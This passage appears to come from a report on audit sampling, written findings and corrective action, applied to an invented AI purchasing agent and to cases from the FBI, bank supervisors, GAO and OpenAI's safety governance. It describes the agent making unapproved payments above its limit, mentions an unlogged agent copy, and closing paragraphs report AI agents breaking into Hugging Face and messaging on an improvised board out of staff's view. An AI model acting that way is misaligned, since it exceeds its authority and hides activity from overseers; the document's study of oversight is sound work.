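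The reviewer can read far fewer sessions by narrowing the list. Suppose that only 400 sessions involved a payment above $5,000 and that all 20 breaches are among them. A random sample of about 55 of those 400 sessions has a 95% chance of including a breach. However, the narrower list would miss an order that the agent split into two payments of $3,000. A sensible reviewer would therefore take most of the sample from the large payments and some from the rest.

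These percentages do not apply when the company chooses the sample. The formula requires every session to have the same known chance of selection, and nobody knows the chance that a purchasing manager will pick a particular session. If the manager deliberately leaves out the 20 bad sessions, the probability of finding a breach is zero, even if the company hands over all 19,980 others. The sample can also be biased without any dishonesty. Staff asked for 300 examples may pick those with the most complete paperwork because they are the easiest to retrieve, and this would tend to exclude sessions with a missing approval. A clean result would then be evidence only about the 300 sessions examined.

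Reviewers who choose records by their own judgement may find more problems, because they can go straight to the most suspicious ones, but they can't generalize their results to the whole list. For a random draw to be fair, the company should hand over the complete list before the reviewer picks session numbers, so that nobody can tidy or remove the chosen records. The reviewer also needs reason to believe the list is complete, since no sampling method can select a session that was never logged.

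### Cross-checking and the closing meeting

Military inspectors use the term "cross-walking" for checking what they saw, read or heard against another source, either higher in the chain of command or in a different unit. For the purchasing agent, the bank's record can confirm the amount and date of a payment, and the approver can confirm having seen it. The reviewed party has the most influence over this check when it controls both sources. If the company's engineers produce the log extract and also supply the bank statement, the reviewer would do better to ask the bank directly for a copy, with the company's consent.

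Under the military guide, inspectors do much of their cross-checking after the closing meeting, so they must leave anything they have not yet validated out of their closing briefing. They may name people and units only for good news, and they must never declare a programme good or bad outright. The sample closing briefing has a full slide of good news, and its closest thing to criticism is a suggestion that lawyers provide more training. These rules protect people from hasty accusations, but a manager who hears only the closing briefing could get too favourable an impression.

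The reviewed party can correct mistakes at this stage, but it can also press for softer wording or produce documents that were missing earlier. A reviewer can accept a late document but should record when it arrived. In the military procedure, the people who will have to fix a problem get a briefing before the commander does, but the inspectors do not need their agreement. Inspectors must report suspected illegal or improper intelligence activities immediately, without waiting for these steps.

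### Announced and unannounced visits

Giving little or no warning of a visit seems the obvious way to prevent much of this preparation. Hospitals are a good place to look for evidence because outside surveyors regularly inspect them against published standards. *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals’ Patient Safety* distinguishes short-notice visits, with perhaps 48 hours' warning, from visits with no warning. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, introduced unannounced visits in the 2000s. It expects hospitals to be continually ready, according to *The impact of hospital accreditation on quality measures*.

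In a Danish trial, Ehlers and colleagues found that unannounced surveys were no more effective than announced ones at detecting quality problems in hospitals. They did not examine whether the possibility of a surprise visit changes how hospitals behave during the rest of the year, which is a large part of the case for unannounced surveys. Australia tried short-notice visits in 2017 and later made them compulsory for all its public and private hospitals.

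The value of inspection is uncertain. *A systematic review of hospital accreditation* describes an earlier review by Flodgren and colleagues for Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence. They found only two studies good enough to include: a randomised trial in 20 South African public hospitals, and a study that tracked infection rates in British hospitals under an inspection programme. They could not draw firm conclusions from these studies.

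A likely reason for the Danish result is that a hospital cannot change its staffing or habits much in a few weeks, so surveyors see similar problems with or without notice. An unannounced review should matter more when the reviewed party can quickly create or repair the evidence. An AI agent's settings are evidence of this kind because an engineer can change them in minutes.

The contents of the notice also matter, because reviewers can announce the date of a visit and still keep secret which records they will examine. The back-checks in Gujarat came without warning, but we cannot tell from the trial how much the surprise contributed. The FBI's experience with its surveillance applications shows more directly what an office can do when it knows which files reviewers will open.

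### The FBI's surveillance applications

Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, the FBI must ask a special court for permission to monitor or search people in the United States whom it suspects of acting for a foreign power. The court normally hears only the government's side. The target does not know about the hearing and generally cannot challenge the order later, so the judge depends on the application's facts being right.

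In November 2000, the court raised concerns about errors in 75 applications. The FBI responded in 2001 with checks known as the Woods Procedures. For each application, the agent on the case had to compile a "Woods File" containing a document to support every factual statement. A supervisor then had to check the file and sign a form before the application went to court. The FBI's own standard required applications to be "scrupulously accurate".

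The FBI and the Justice Department also reviewed the accuracy of some applications after the court approved them. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021), the chief lawyer in each FBI field office reviewed one or two active applications every six months. Lawyers from the department's National Security Division reviewed at least one application a year in each of 25 to 30 field offices. The field office lawyers could choose the files for their own reviews until the FBI ended this practice.

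The field offices knew in advance which applications the reviewers would examine. Michael Horowitz, then the department's Inspector General, explained the consequences in *Management Advisory Memorandum for the Director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation* (2020). Each office was expected to gather evidence for the chosen application before the reviewers arrived. It could use the Woods File if it had a good one, but it could also search the rest of the FBI's records. FBI policy recommended that supervisors go through the file again before a review.

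The reviews therefore tested whether the FBI could support a statement at the time of the review, not whether anybody had supported it before the judge read it. Horowitz pointed out that this method should find fewer unsupported facts than a check of the Woods File alone.

#### What the auditors found

In December 2019, Horowitz's office reported serious errors in four applications that the FBI had made about one American during its "Crossfire Hurricane" investigation. It then opened a wider audit to find out whether other applications had similar errors. The auditors visited eight field offices and selected 29 applications from more than 700 that those offices had submitted between October 2014 and September 2019. They compared each application with its Woods File, but did not look for support elsewhere or judge how serious each problem was.

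The FBI could not find the original Woods File for 4 of the 29 applications, and in 3 of these cases did not know whether one had ever existed. By March 2020, the auditors had found problems in all of the other 25 applications, averaging about 20 per application and ranging from fewer than 5 to about 65.

The earlier accuracy reviews found fewer problems per application. For the same eight offices, the auditors read 34 review reports covering 42 applications. The reports listed no problems for three applications and about 390 for the other 39, an average of roughly 9 across all 42. Only one application was in both groups, and the two kinds of review accepted different evidence, so the difference doesn't show that advance notice hid half the problems.

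After the memorandum, the court ordered the government to assess the 29 applications. FBI lawyers searched all the available records, and by October 2020 the department had reported 209 errors in 27 of the applications. The auditors had raised concerns related to 162 of these errors, and the FBI found the other 47 itself. The auditors also counted a separate 209 cases in which the Woods File lacked adequate support but the FBI later located it elsewhere. In total, there were 418 failures to follow the procedures, half of which were errors in what the court had read.

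The department classified the 209 errors as follows:

| Type of error | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 4 | The application did not explain that the target had made certain remarks to provoke the police |
| Departure from the source document | 93 | The target returned from a different country than the one stated |
| Wrong date | 42 | A records check dated November 2015 had taken place in July |
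| Typing error | 38 | "will be ready" instead of "I'll be ready" |
| No support found | 17 | No document showed that information had come from the target's relative |
| Wrong source named | 15 | Information attributed to social media had come from an informant |

An error was material if it was relevant to whether the court had probable cause, the legal ground for an order. Three applications contained the four material errors. Besides leaving out context about the remarks, the FBI described a target's support for a cause as support for a specific group, gave too recent a date for the use of a bank account without clear evidence, and omitted a required statement about an informant's reliability.

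Clerical errors, meaning typing and date errors, made up 80 of the 209. This count is on the high side because the date category includes errors of any length. Another 125 were neither clerical nor, in the department's view, material.

After the FBI's search, about 7 errors per application remained in the auditors' sample, close to the roughly 9 found in the earlier announced reviews. The counts are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that the announced reviews were fairly good at finding incorrect statements. The reviews were much worse at revealing missing or incomplete Woods Files, because an office with notice could gather the documents again. FBI headquarters tracked the field lawyers' reports only to confirm that the reviews had taken place, and nobody there analysed the results as a whole.

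#### The missing files

The FBI then made an inventory of the Woods Files for more than 7,000 applications from January 2015 to March 2020. Using the FBI's documents, the auditors counted at least 183 files that were missing or incomplete, including the four they already knew about. That is under 3% of the total, compared with 14% in the sample of 29. The auditors had chosen the 29 by judgement and stated that their results could not be projected to other applications. Applying the 14% to all 7,000 would have predicted almost 1,000 such files.

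The inventory was not neutral either. The field offices checked their own files and reported the results in hundreds of documents with different formats, so the count of 183 is a minimum. In November 2020, the government told the court that the FBI had accounted for all of its files, but did not say how many the offices had just reassembled. An office could count a missing file as accounted for if it replaced the file before the deadline. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General concluded that the court could not tell from this how poorly the FBI had followed its own procedures.

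#### The department's reply and the reforms

The department's main defence was that none of the 209 errors had affected the court's grounds for approving surveillance. The FBI added that the first 14 applications it reassessed contained about 2,651 factual statements, of which it had flagged 64, or 2.4%. A commentary published on Lawfare, a website about national security law, also described the mistakes as mostly technical and said that none had changed the outcome of an application.

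That describes most of the errors fairly, but the department was judging the importance of its own mistakes, a question the auditors had deliberately left open. In 30 cases, FBI field staff denied that a problem was an error, but the department's lawyers later reported it to the court as one. One of these was a material omission that the field office had called "subjective". The auditors' test was also poorly suited to finding facts that the FBI had left out, because a Woods File supports only what an application contains. In the earlier case of the four applications, the department itself had concluded that at least two lacked sufficient grounds.

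The FBI accepted all the recommendations addressed to it in 2021 but denied that its public statements had shown a tolerance for error. The National Security Division replied that the court's rules required it to separate material errors from others. Both had already begun to change their procedures, and these were the main reforms by September 2021:

- The National Security Division no longer planned to tell field offices in advance which applications it would examine on its regular visits. It also began to record documents missing from the Woods File.
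- FBI headquarters, and no longer the field office lawyers, chose the applications for the FBI's own reviews.
- The FBI required a separate Woods File for each application, normally in electronic form, and supervisors had to check every factual statement against its supporting document.
- From May 2020, the division also reviewed some applications for important omissions. It covered 42 applications in this way between August 2020 and February 2021, and checked the accuracy of 30.

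The field offices still knew when the division was coming, but they could no longer prepare a particular file for the visit. The auditors also wanted the FBI to consider having someone independent of the investigation verify the Woods File before an application went to court, because agents and supervisors who know a case well may assume a statement is supported without checking. The FBI was still evaluating that proposal in September 2021.

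## Written findings, required responses and proof of correction

A reviewer who finds a breach during a site visit still has to get it corrected. This usually happens in writing. The reviewer sends a finding, the reviewed party answers by a set date, and somebody later decides whether the problem is gone. An organisation can complete all these steps and correct very little, for example if the reviewer identifies the wrong cause or nobody checks the promised repair.

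### Writing the finding

Suppose that the reviewer of the purchasing agent obtains the bank's list of all 400 payments above $5,000 in January and compares it with the company's approval records. Fourteen of the payments, including the one for $7,200, have no approval. The finding could read as follows:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Criterion | The purchasing policy requires a human to approve any payment above $5,000 before it goes out. |
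| Condition | Between January 9 and January 31, the agent made 14 of 400 such payments without approval. They total $103,600. A list of payment numbers is attached. |
| Cause | A software update on January 8 stopped the payment tool from checking payments to "preferred suppliers". Nobody tested the approval check after the update. |
| Effect | The company paid $103,600 without anyone's consent. The goods arrived at normal prices, but the tool would also have paid a false invoice in a preferred supplier's name. |
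| Recommendation | Restore the check for all suppliers, test it after every update, and search for other unapproved payments since January 8. |

Without the criterion, the purchasing manager could dismiss the finding as the reviewer's opinion about good practice. The condition needs numbers and a list so that the company can look up each payment and dispute any listed in error, which it could not do if the finding said only "Several large payments lacked approval." Managers use the effect to judge how urgent the problem is. The reviewer has to mention here that the goods arrived, because a finding that implied a loss of $103,600 would be misleading.

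The correction depends most on the cause, which is also the part of a finding that a reviewer is most likely to get wrong. If the reviewer had blamed staff for ignoring the policy, the company would probably have trained its staff, and the payment tool would have kept paying preferred suppliers without requesting approval.

US bank examiners include the bank's commitment to correct a problem in the written finding. *Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) is a manual for examiners at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. A "matter requiring attention" (MRA) is a written concern that the bank's board and managers must address. Examiners write it under five headings: concern, cause, consequence, corrective action and commitment. The commitment names the people responsible and gives a timetable. Each MRA covers only one concern. If the cause is unclear,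 examiners tell the bank to investigate it as part of the correction.

The manual also forbids phrases such as "we recommend" and "management should", because a bank could take them to mean that the correction is optional. Examiners must explain what the bank needs to fix without prescribing in detail how to fix it. The same approach is sensible for reviews of a purchasing agent, because the company's engineers know the payment tool better than the reviewer does, and a reviewer who designed the repair would later have to judge their own work.

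### A weak response and an adequate one

The invented company might reply: "We take this matter seriously. All 14 payments were for genuine purchases. We have reminded staff of the policy and are strengthening our processes." This response is weak even if every sentence is true. The company neither accepts nor disputes the finding, and its remedy for a software fault is a reminder to staff. It also gives no date, names nobody as responsible and ignores the request to look for more payments.

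The White House Office of Management and Budget's *Revised Circular A-50* (2024) sets out how US federal agencies must respond to auditors' recommendations. An agency that agrees with a recommendation must include planned corrective actions, where appropriate, and dates for them. An agency that disagrees must explain why, and must give the legal basis if the dispute is about the law or its officials' authority.

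An adequate response from the company could contain the following:

- It accepts 12 of the 14 cases. It disputes the other two and attaches e-mails in which a manager approved them before payment.
- Since March 3, the payment tool has refused all payments above $5,000 to preferred suppliers, and staff make these payments by hand.
- The head of payments engineering will install a repaired approval check by June 15. An automatic test will run after every later update and block the update if the check fails.
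- By April 15, the finance department will compare every payment since January 8 with the approval records. It will also look for orders that the agent split into smaller payments.

The temporary block matters because the permanent repair will take until June. Reviewers rarely see every case, so searching past payments is also important. In a 2020 inspection described by GAO, a military unit gave the Pentagon's inspectors a briefing that contained unauthorised information about Americans. The unit then searched its other work and found 12 more products with information about Americans.

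Bank supervisors call such a search a "lookback". Searching old records can be expensive, so the OCC lets its examiners require a lookback only in limited circumstances, such as a suspected pattern of violations or widespread inaccuracies in the bank's records. The search costs the purchasing company little if its payment and approval records use the same order numbers. If they don't, someone may have to match thousands of payments by hand.

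### Evidence for closing the finding

In June the company reports that it has restored the check. An e-mail from the head of engineering would show that the company believes this. The record of the software change would show what the engineers altered and when, but not whether the fix works.

The reviewer could then test the live payment tool with orders of $4,999 and $5,001, for both preferred and ordinary suppliers, and with one order split into two payments of $3,000. If the tool holds the right ones for approval, the check works under those conditions. To find out whether it also works in daily use, the reviewer would ask the bank for a new list of payments above $5,000 and match each one to an earlier approval. The reviewer would also want the results of the search back to January 8.

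A short trial period can lead a reviewer to close a finding when nothing has changed. In January, 3.5% of the large payments lacked approval. If the repair had no effect and each new payment still had a 3.5% chance of going out unapproved, the probability of seeing no breach in 30 payments would be about 34% (0.965^30). For 100 payments, about a week's worth, it would be roughly 3%. This calculation assumes that breaches occur independently, but they depended on the supplier, so the reviewer should also check that the 100 include enough payments to preferred suppliers.

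The reviewer also needs records made when the events happened. An approval entered in June for a January payment would complete the file but would not make the payment compliant. Similarly, FBI field offices could reassemble a missing file before reviewers came to read it.

### Response rules in five fields

Professional reviewers work under very different rules about what the reviewed party must do next. The table compares five of them.

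| Rule | Legal force | Deadline | Right to disagree | Who closes the finding | What follows silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA Form 483 | Lists inspectors' observations; the agency has not yet decided that the law was broken, and a reply is voluntary | 15 business days, if the company wants the FDA to consider its reply before deciding on a warning letter | Yes, in the reply | The FDA, often after a later inspection | The FDA can decide on a warning letter without the company's explanation |
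| NRC notice of violation | Binding regulation | 20 days, or another time stated in the notice, where the NRC requires a reply | Yes, in the reply | The NRC | The NRC can demand information or issue an order |
| OMB Circular A-50 | Directive to federal agencies | Six months to settle the response, under the earlier text | Yes, with reasons | Usually agency management, overseen by a follow-up official | The matter goes to the follow-up official |
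| OCC matter requiring attention | Supervisory demand that the bank must address | 30 days to commit to corrective action, if the bank did not do so during the examination | Yes, by appeal | OCC examiners | The OCC can take enforcement action |
| ISO nonconformity | Contract between the organisation and its certifier | Set by the certifier | Yes, by appeal to the certifier | The certifier | The certifier can refuse, suspend or withdraw the certificate |

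The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lists possible violations on a Form 483, which it gives to the company at the end of an inspection of a site such as a drug factory. Replying is voluntary, but a company that doesn't reply within 15 business days loses its best chance to explain itself before the agency decides what to do.

Under section 2.201 of its rules, as published by the eCFR, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can require a nuclear licensee to reply to a notice of violation when it believes the licensee has not already addressed everything in the notice. The licensee may have to describe the corrective steps it has taken and "the results achieved", the steps still to come, and the date of full compliance. Under a parallel rule on exports and imports, NRC's *Notice of violation*, an inadequate or late reply can lead to an order to show cause, which is an order to explain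 why the commission should not act.

The six-month limit for federal agencies comes from an earlier version of OMB Circular A-50. The Department of Commerce's *Audit and Evaluation Resolution Timeline* (2022) divides such a period into steps. The audited unit has 60 days to send an action plan, and the inspector general's office has 15 more to accept or reject it. If they disagree, they have until day 105 to decide on attempts to settle the dispute. A training presentation by the inspector general's office at the National Endowment for the Arts adds the useful safeguard that the senior official who oversees follow-up should not also be the manager responsible for the corrective action.

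ISO's rules apply to management systems, the policies and procedures an organisation uses to control its work. When a certifier finds a nonconformity, meaning a requirement the organisation has not met, the organisation must analyse the cause and describe its correction. The certifier then verifies that the correction worked. ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, also requires organisations to deal with nonconformities and their causes. But if internal auditors raise the nonconformity, the organisation itself decides when to close it.

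The reviewers in the table are backed by a statute, a directive or a certificate, but AI companies mostly respond to outside recommendations on terms they have agreed to themselves.

### Duties to answer, correct and prove

A duty to answer requires only a reply, so the purchasing company could satisfy it by sending its weak response on time. A duty to correct requires the company to fix the problem, which it could do by repairing the payment tool without telling the reviewer. A duty to prove correction also requires the company to give the reviewer enough evidence to confirm the repair. Without that evidence, the reviewer keeps the finding open, even if the company fixed the problem months ago.

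One of these duties often applies without the others. For minor violations, the NRC normally issues no formal citation, and its inspectors briefly describe the corrective action in their own report. This avoids an exchange of letters over small problems, but the licensee must still follow the rule it broke.

OCC examiners use three kinds of written criticism, which differ in what the bank must do in response. A matter requiring attention (MRA) requires the bank to commit to an action, carry it out and have it validated. For a lesser breach of law, which the OCC calls an "other violation", examiners can require the bank to correct the problem but cannot ask for a plan or track the correction, and the bank does not have to report back. A "supervisory observation" describes a weakness but does not require the bank to act.

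Even for an MRA, much of the proof of correction can come from inside the bank. Examiners who rate the bank's internal audit unit as satisfactory must rely substantially on its validation work. They validate the correction themselves if the unit has not done so or has a poor rating. This avoids duplicate checks and rewards banks for maintaining a strong audit unit, but it also makes closure depend partly on how accurately examiners rated the unit.

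### Changes to the bank rules in 2026

Bank supervisors rewrote these procedures while this kind of review was becoming relevant to AI. The OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises about 2,700 banks, adopted a joint rule on MRAs that takes effect on November 2, 2026. Under the rule (Federal Register, 2026), an examiner may issue an MRA if a bank has broken a banking or banking-related law, or if it has acted contrary to accepted standards of prudent operation in a way that has caused, or could reasonably be expected to cause, material harm to its finances. A material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund is also grounds for an MRA.

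The agencies intend to issue MRAs only for "substantive" violations of law, such as those that form a pattern, involve misconduct by insiders or have more than a minimal effect on customers. The published rule does not contain that limit, but OCC's *Matters Requiring Attention for Violations of Laws and Regulations* (2026) proposes to add one by separating substantive violations from "technical" ones. Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026) notes that the Federal Reserve, which supervises other banks, did not join the rule but has adopted comparable standards through guidance.

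If the invented company in the purchasing finding were a bank, $103,600 in unapproved payments for goods that arrived would probably not threaten its finances, and an internal approval rule is not a banking law. Examiners might therefore offer only a supervisory observation. To go further, they would need to argue that the missing check could reasonably be expected to cause material harm, for instance because the same tool could pay out much larger sums.

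Supporters of the rule told the agencies that bank staff were spending more and more time on examiners' demands, many of them unrelated to financial risk. Opponents replied that weak policies and procedures can be early signs of financial trouble. The agencies disagreed, saying this did not match their experience, and argued that the new standard would still have let examiners warn Silicon Valley Bank about rising interest rates before it failed in 2023. They did not test either claim with data on past matters requiring attention (MRAs). The OCC expects banks to save more than $100 million, mainly because it will issue fewer MRAs.

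A bank must act on an MRA, but the Federal Register clarifies that failing to do so is not in itself an "unsafe or unsound practice", one of the grounds for enforcement. To take enforcement action, the OCC would have to show that the underlying conduct meets that standard, or rely on another ground such as a violation of law.

The OCC also changed when examiners close an MRA. It and the FDIC had often kept MRAs open long after the bank had fixed the problem, to see whether the fix lasted. The agencies argue that this inflated the number of open matters and distracted bank boards. OCC examiners must now close an MRA once they confirm that the correction is in place and effective, without waiting for a period of sustained performance. If the same problem returns within three years of closure, they can issue a "repeat" MRA.

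Closing a finding early may do little harm if it concerns a bank procedure that changes once a year. It looks riskier for an AI agent whose software changes every few weeks, since the next update could remove the approval check as the January update did. A reviewer could reasonably close the purchasing finding in June if the automatic test blocks faulty updates. Without that test, a few months of clean payments would be much better evidence.

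### Sending a draft for comment

In the purchasing case, the reviewer sends the company a draft and learns about the two e-mailed approvals. The final finding should then cover 12 unapproved payments, so the reviewer doesn't publish a mistake that the company could use to discredit the rest.

The company may also use the draft to bargain. It could ask the reviewer to replace "without approval" with "with incomplete documentation", which would make an unauthorised payment look like a filing problem. It could repair the tool before the report comes out and ask the reviewer to describe the fault in the past tense or leave it out. It could also delay its reply. According to GAO (2024), the Department of Defense sent about 51% of its comments on GAO's draft reports after the deadline. It was also late with 65% of its reviews for sensitive information and 50% of its reviews for classified information.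 The summary figures don't separate deliberate delay from overwork, but a late reply can postpone publication either way.

The reviewer can benefit from the company's comments on a draft while limiting the company's influence by changing the draft only when evidence supports it, recording every change, and publishing the company's objections next to the finding. A deadline for comments also helps if the reviewer is free to publish without them once it passes. GAO followed part of this practice in its 2024 report on the Pentagon's intelligence oversight office. It accepted technical corrections, printed the Defense Department's written comments in an appendix, and kept a recommendation that the department only partly agreed with.

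### The Pentagon's untracked recommendations

That report is a good example of a reviewer that wrote many findings and often did not know what happened next. The office carried out 25 inspections between 2017 and 2022, a span that GAO describes as five years although it covers six calendar years. The results were as follows:

| Type of result | Number | Recommended actions |
|---|---|---|
| Findings: departures from law or policy | 104 | 119 |
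| Observations: problems that broke no law or policy | 192 | 155 |
| Policy and support issues for a higher headquarters | 54 | 55 |
| Total | 350 | 329 |

Some findings were serious. In 2020, for example, inspectors found military units producing intelligence products without authority. They recommended that the component work with two Pentagon policy offices on a proper way to get those units the intelligence they needed. Others were closer to gaps in training. In 2017, inspectors met imagery analysts who did not know how to request images from the responsible agency or how to store them.

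The office had a web-based database with fields for each finding, the action taken and the completion date. But staff entered the information by hand and chose which findings to follow up and what to record. GAO searched the database for two inspections of the National Guard Bureau, from 2017 and 2020, and found none of their findings or recommendations. The office could not tell GAO how far the inspected components had carried out its earlier recommendations.

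The office's head said that it had lacked the resources to monitor its findings before 2022. It had four staff in October 2023, down from six in 2021, and oversaw the intelligence activities of 26 components. In 2022 it began requiring corrective action plans for new findings, but this did not show whether earlier ones had been resolved.

GAO accepted that such a small office might be unable to check everything and suggested less demanding options. Each component could send a status report on all its unaddressed recommendations, or a senior official could certify in a memorandum that the component had dealt with earlier issues. Either step would have given the office a complete list to start from. A signed memorandum is still far from proof, because the component would be vouching for its own corrections, so the office would need to test at least some of them.

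The department agreed to improve its monitoring. It also agreed to reduce the risks of stopping inspections, but denied that fewer inspections would mean fewer chances to find improper activities. GAO's remaining recommendation was for the office's new department-wide assessments to fully meet 22 quality standards. One standard concerned how to report findings, and GAO was unsure whether the office would include the condition, criteria, cause and effect. The department replied that some of the standards did not apply to the office's work, but did not say which.

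GAO has since closed all three recommendations as implemented. In 2025 the office developed a reporting tool to monitor "current oversight findings". It also issued written procedures with guidance on all 22 standards. GAO closed the recommendation about inspections because the office had resumed visits and inspections in 2024 and 2025.

The evidence for these closures is uneven. The visits had already taken place, so GAO could confirm that the office was active again. For the tool and the procedures, GAO reviewed documents but did not report in its public entries any test of whether staff used them well. GAO had asked the office to meet the 22 standards fully, which requires more than having guidance about them. GAO also did not report in those entries how many of the 329 older recommendations the components had carried out. It may have learned more than it published, but a reader who sees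 only "Closed – Implemented" cannot tell whether the units that worked without authority in 2020 have stopped.

### How many recommendations are carried out

Auditors watch important recommendations more closely, so figures on follow-up are easier to find for those. In June 2023, GAO had 89 open priority recommendations to the Department of Defense. According to GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2024), the department had implemented 19 of them, or 21%, by July 2024. At that pace, it would need about five years to clear the original list.

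That figure makes the department look slower than it probably is. GAO's list contained only recommendations that were still open in June 2023, so it left out any that the department had carried out quickly. Some of the open recommendations also concerned hard problems, such as maintaining the F-35 fighter aircraft. GAO reported in 2024 that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, had 45 open recommendations. Turning this number into a rate would require knowing how many recommendations GAO had made and when.

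A high closure rate can be just as misleading. Suppose the invented company closed 18 of the 20 findings it received last year, a rate of 90%. If those 18 concerned missing signatures and outdated manuals, and the two still open concern the approval check and an unlogged copy of the agent in the warehouse, the company's main risks are still in place.

The rate also depends on what is counted. A rate calculated from the Pentagon office's database would have left out every finding that staff had never entered. The number of open findings can also fall without any correction. Bloomberg Law's *OCC Joins Fed Push to Trim Supervisory Red Flags Issued to Banks* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the OCC began reviewing all outstanding MRAs that had not yet led to enforcement, with a focus on material financial harm. Any that it withdraws as immaterial will drop off the list of open matters, whether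 or not the bank has changed anything. The OCC's manual also allows closure when a problem is no longer a concern because circumstances have changed, for example if a bank has sold the business involved.

People call a finding "closed" with different amounts of proof that it was corrected. This is an old problem in the US government. GAO listed reports from 1978 to 1988 on federal managers' neglect of audit findings. It then examined whether managers at four agencies closed recommendations only after completing all the corrective action, and whether they recorded their reasons.

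A more informative measure tracks all the findings from one period and groups the closed ones by reason for closure. Suppose the purchasing company received 40 findings in 2024. Two years later, its reviewers have closed 24 after testing the repair, 8 on a manager's assurance and 3 because the company stopped using the system. Five remain open. The closure rate is 88%, but the reviewers have confirmed a working correction for only 60% of the findings. They should also report the age and severity of the five open findings, and how many of the closed problems have come back.

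## Internal reviews in AI companies and in organisations that deploy AI

AI developers and the companies that deploy their models both carry out internal reviews, but they look for very different problems. Before a developer sells a new version of the model behind the purchasing agent, its staff review whether the model is safe to release. The company using the agent then has to check what the model does with the company's tools, permissions and money.

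### OpenAI's reviewers

OpenAI works under two policies. Its *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, is its own method for managing the most severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets its obligations under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. When it published the latter, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation of its approach.

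The Safety Advisory Group is the main internal reviewer. Under the Preparedness Framework, its members read a Capabilities Report, which gives the results of tests for dangerous abilities. If the model may have crossed a danger threshold, they also assess a Safeguards Report, which covers the planned protections, how well they work and what risk remains. They can ask for more tests or recommend release, a more limited release or stronger safeguards.

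OpenAI's review group cannot stop a release. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and can do so without the group. OpenAI's leaders also appoint the group's members for one-year terms and choose its chair. The group is therefore in much the same position as the invented company's compliance officer, who reports to the finance director.

OpenAI promises to record the group's decisions and reasoning, but the Preparedness Framework does not require leaders to answer in writing when they overrule the group. They still face some pressure to justify themselves. Employees can ask for a summary of the group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. OpenAI also promises to publish its reasons for major deployments, though it may redact or summarise them.

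| Reviewer at OpenAI | What they review | Can they stop a release? | Written record or response | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | Test results and safeguards | No | The group's decision and reasons | Summary of tests and reasons for major deployments |
| Chief executive or designee | The group's recommendation | Yes | No separate reply to the group required | Same summary |
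| Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board | Leaders' decisions and safety processes | Yes, under agreements made in 2025 | Can demand reports from leaders | No fixed duty in either framework |
| Board of OpenAI Ireland | Systemic risk, for EU purposes | Not specified | Receives material changes to the governance framework | Changes and reasons within 30 days |
| Staff who carry out the yearly framework assessment | Whether the governance framework is adequate | No | Remediation plan for lapses under the EU Code | Material changes to the framework only |

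Both policies can apply to AI agents. The Preparedness Framework covers significant agents that only OpenAI's staff use, if they are a substantial advance in capability. It also covers major changes in how the company deploys an existing model. The Frontier Governance Framework mostly concerns models that outsiders can use, but it also covers internal use in some cases where a model might get around human oversight.

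Neither review would help much with the invented company's $7,200 payment. OpenAI, for example, counts a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses as severe harm. Its reviewers could assess risks of that size well without learning that a customer's payment tool had stopped requesting approval.

### Internal findings and corrections

OpenAI assesses at least once a year whether its governance framework is still adequate. It has committed to write and carry out a remediation plan if it finds that it has not followed the EU Code, but it does not promise to publish the plan or to have an independent reviewer confirm that it worked. The framework contains no such commitment for failures to comply with California's law.

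Employees can also start a review. Under the Preparedness Framework, anyone at the company may report a suspected violation, and OpenAI commits to tracking and investigating these reports and taking proportionate corrective action where they prove correct. The framework sets no deadline for these steps and does not specify who decides that a case is closed. After a safety incident, the governance framework requires an investigation of the root cause and steps to address it, but a written retrospective is optional.

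When OpenAI judges a model's systemic risk acceptable, it must document its reasons, including foreseeable conditions under which they might no longer hold. It decides every six months whether to update the report on its most capable models, and sooner if it has reason to think the grounds for approval have been seriously undermined. A later reviewer can compare the documented conditions with what happened, which is much easier than reconstructing what managers believed when they approved the release.

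### The Safety and Security Committee

The strongest internal check on OpenAI's leaders is the Safety and Security Committee. It belongs to the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company. In October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure on conditions that included the committee's power to require measures to reduce risk, up to halting the release of a model. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that criticised the restructuring, the agreements also give the committee a contractual right to approve safety-related actions by the company. OpenAI has not published the contract, so outsiders don't know how far that right extends.

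The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had twice formally requested the delay of a model. He said it had also caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review, and that nobody at the company had resisted.

Kolter's testimony is better evidence than a policy document because he gave it in court and it describes what people did. But two formal delays could be many or few, depending on how many releases the committee examined and how risky they were. Kolter was also describing his own committee's work. The reasons for each delay and the changes OpenAI made before release would be more informative.

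OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes further delays, in which the company paused training and decided to hold back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra until it could meet the company's safety standards. A model now needs a safety review before it can move from research to internal use, and another before public release. The resulting decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board committee, wording that allows for decisions that neither body examines.

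### Criticism after the summer of 2026

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, critics asked what the committee had known. Not For Private Gain pointed out that some OpenAI staff had seen agents exchanging messages on an improvised message board as early as May, but had not understood its significance. The coalition could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about this or about earlier failures. OpenAI announced that the committee would oversee the investigation of the breach. The coalition considered this appropriate but doubted that the committee had the means to do it well.

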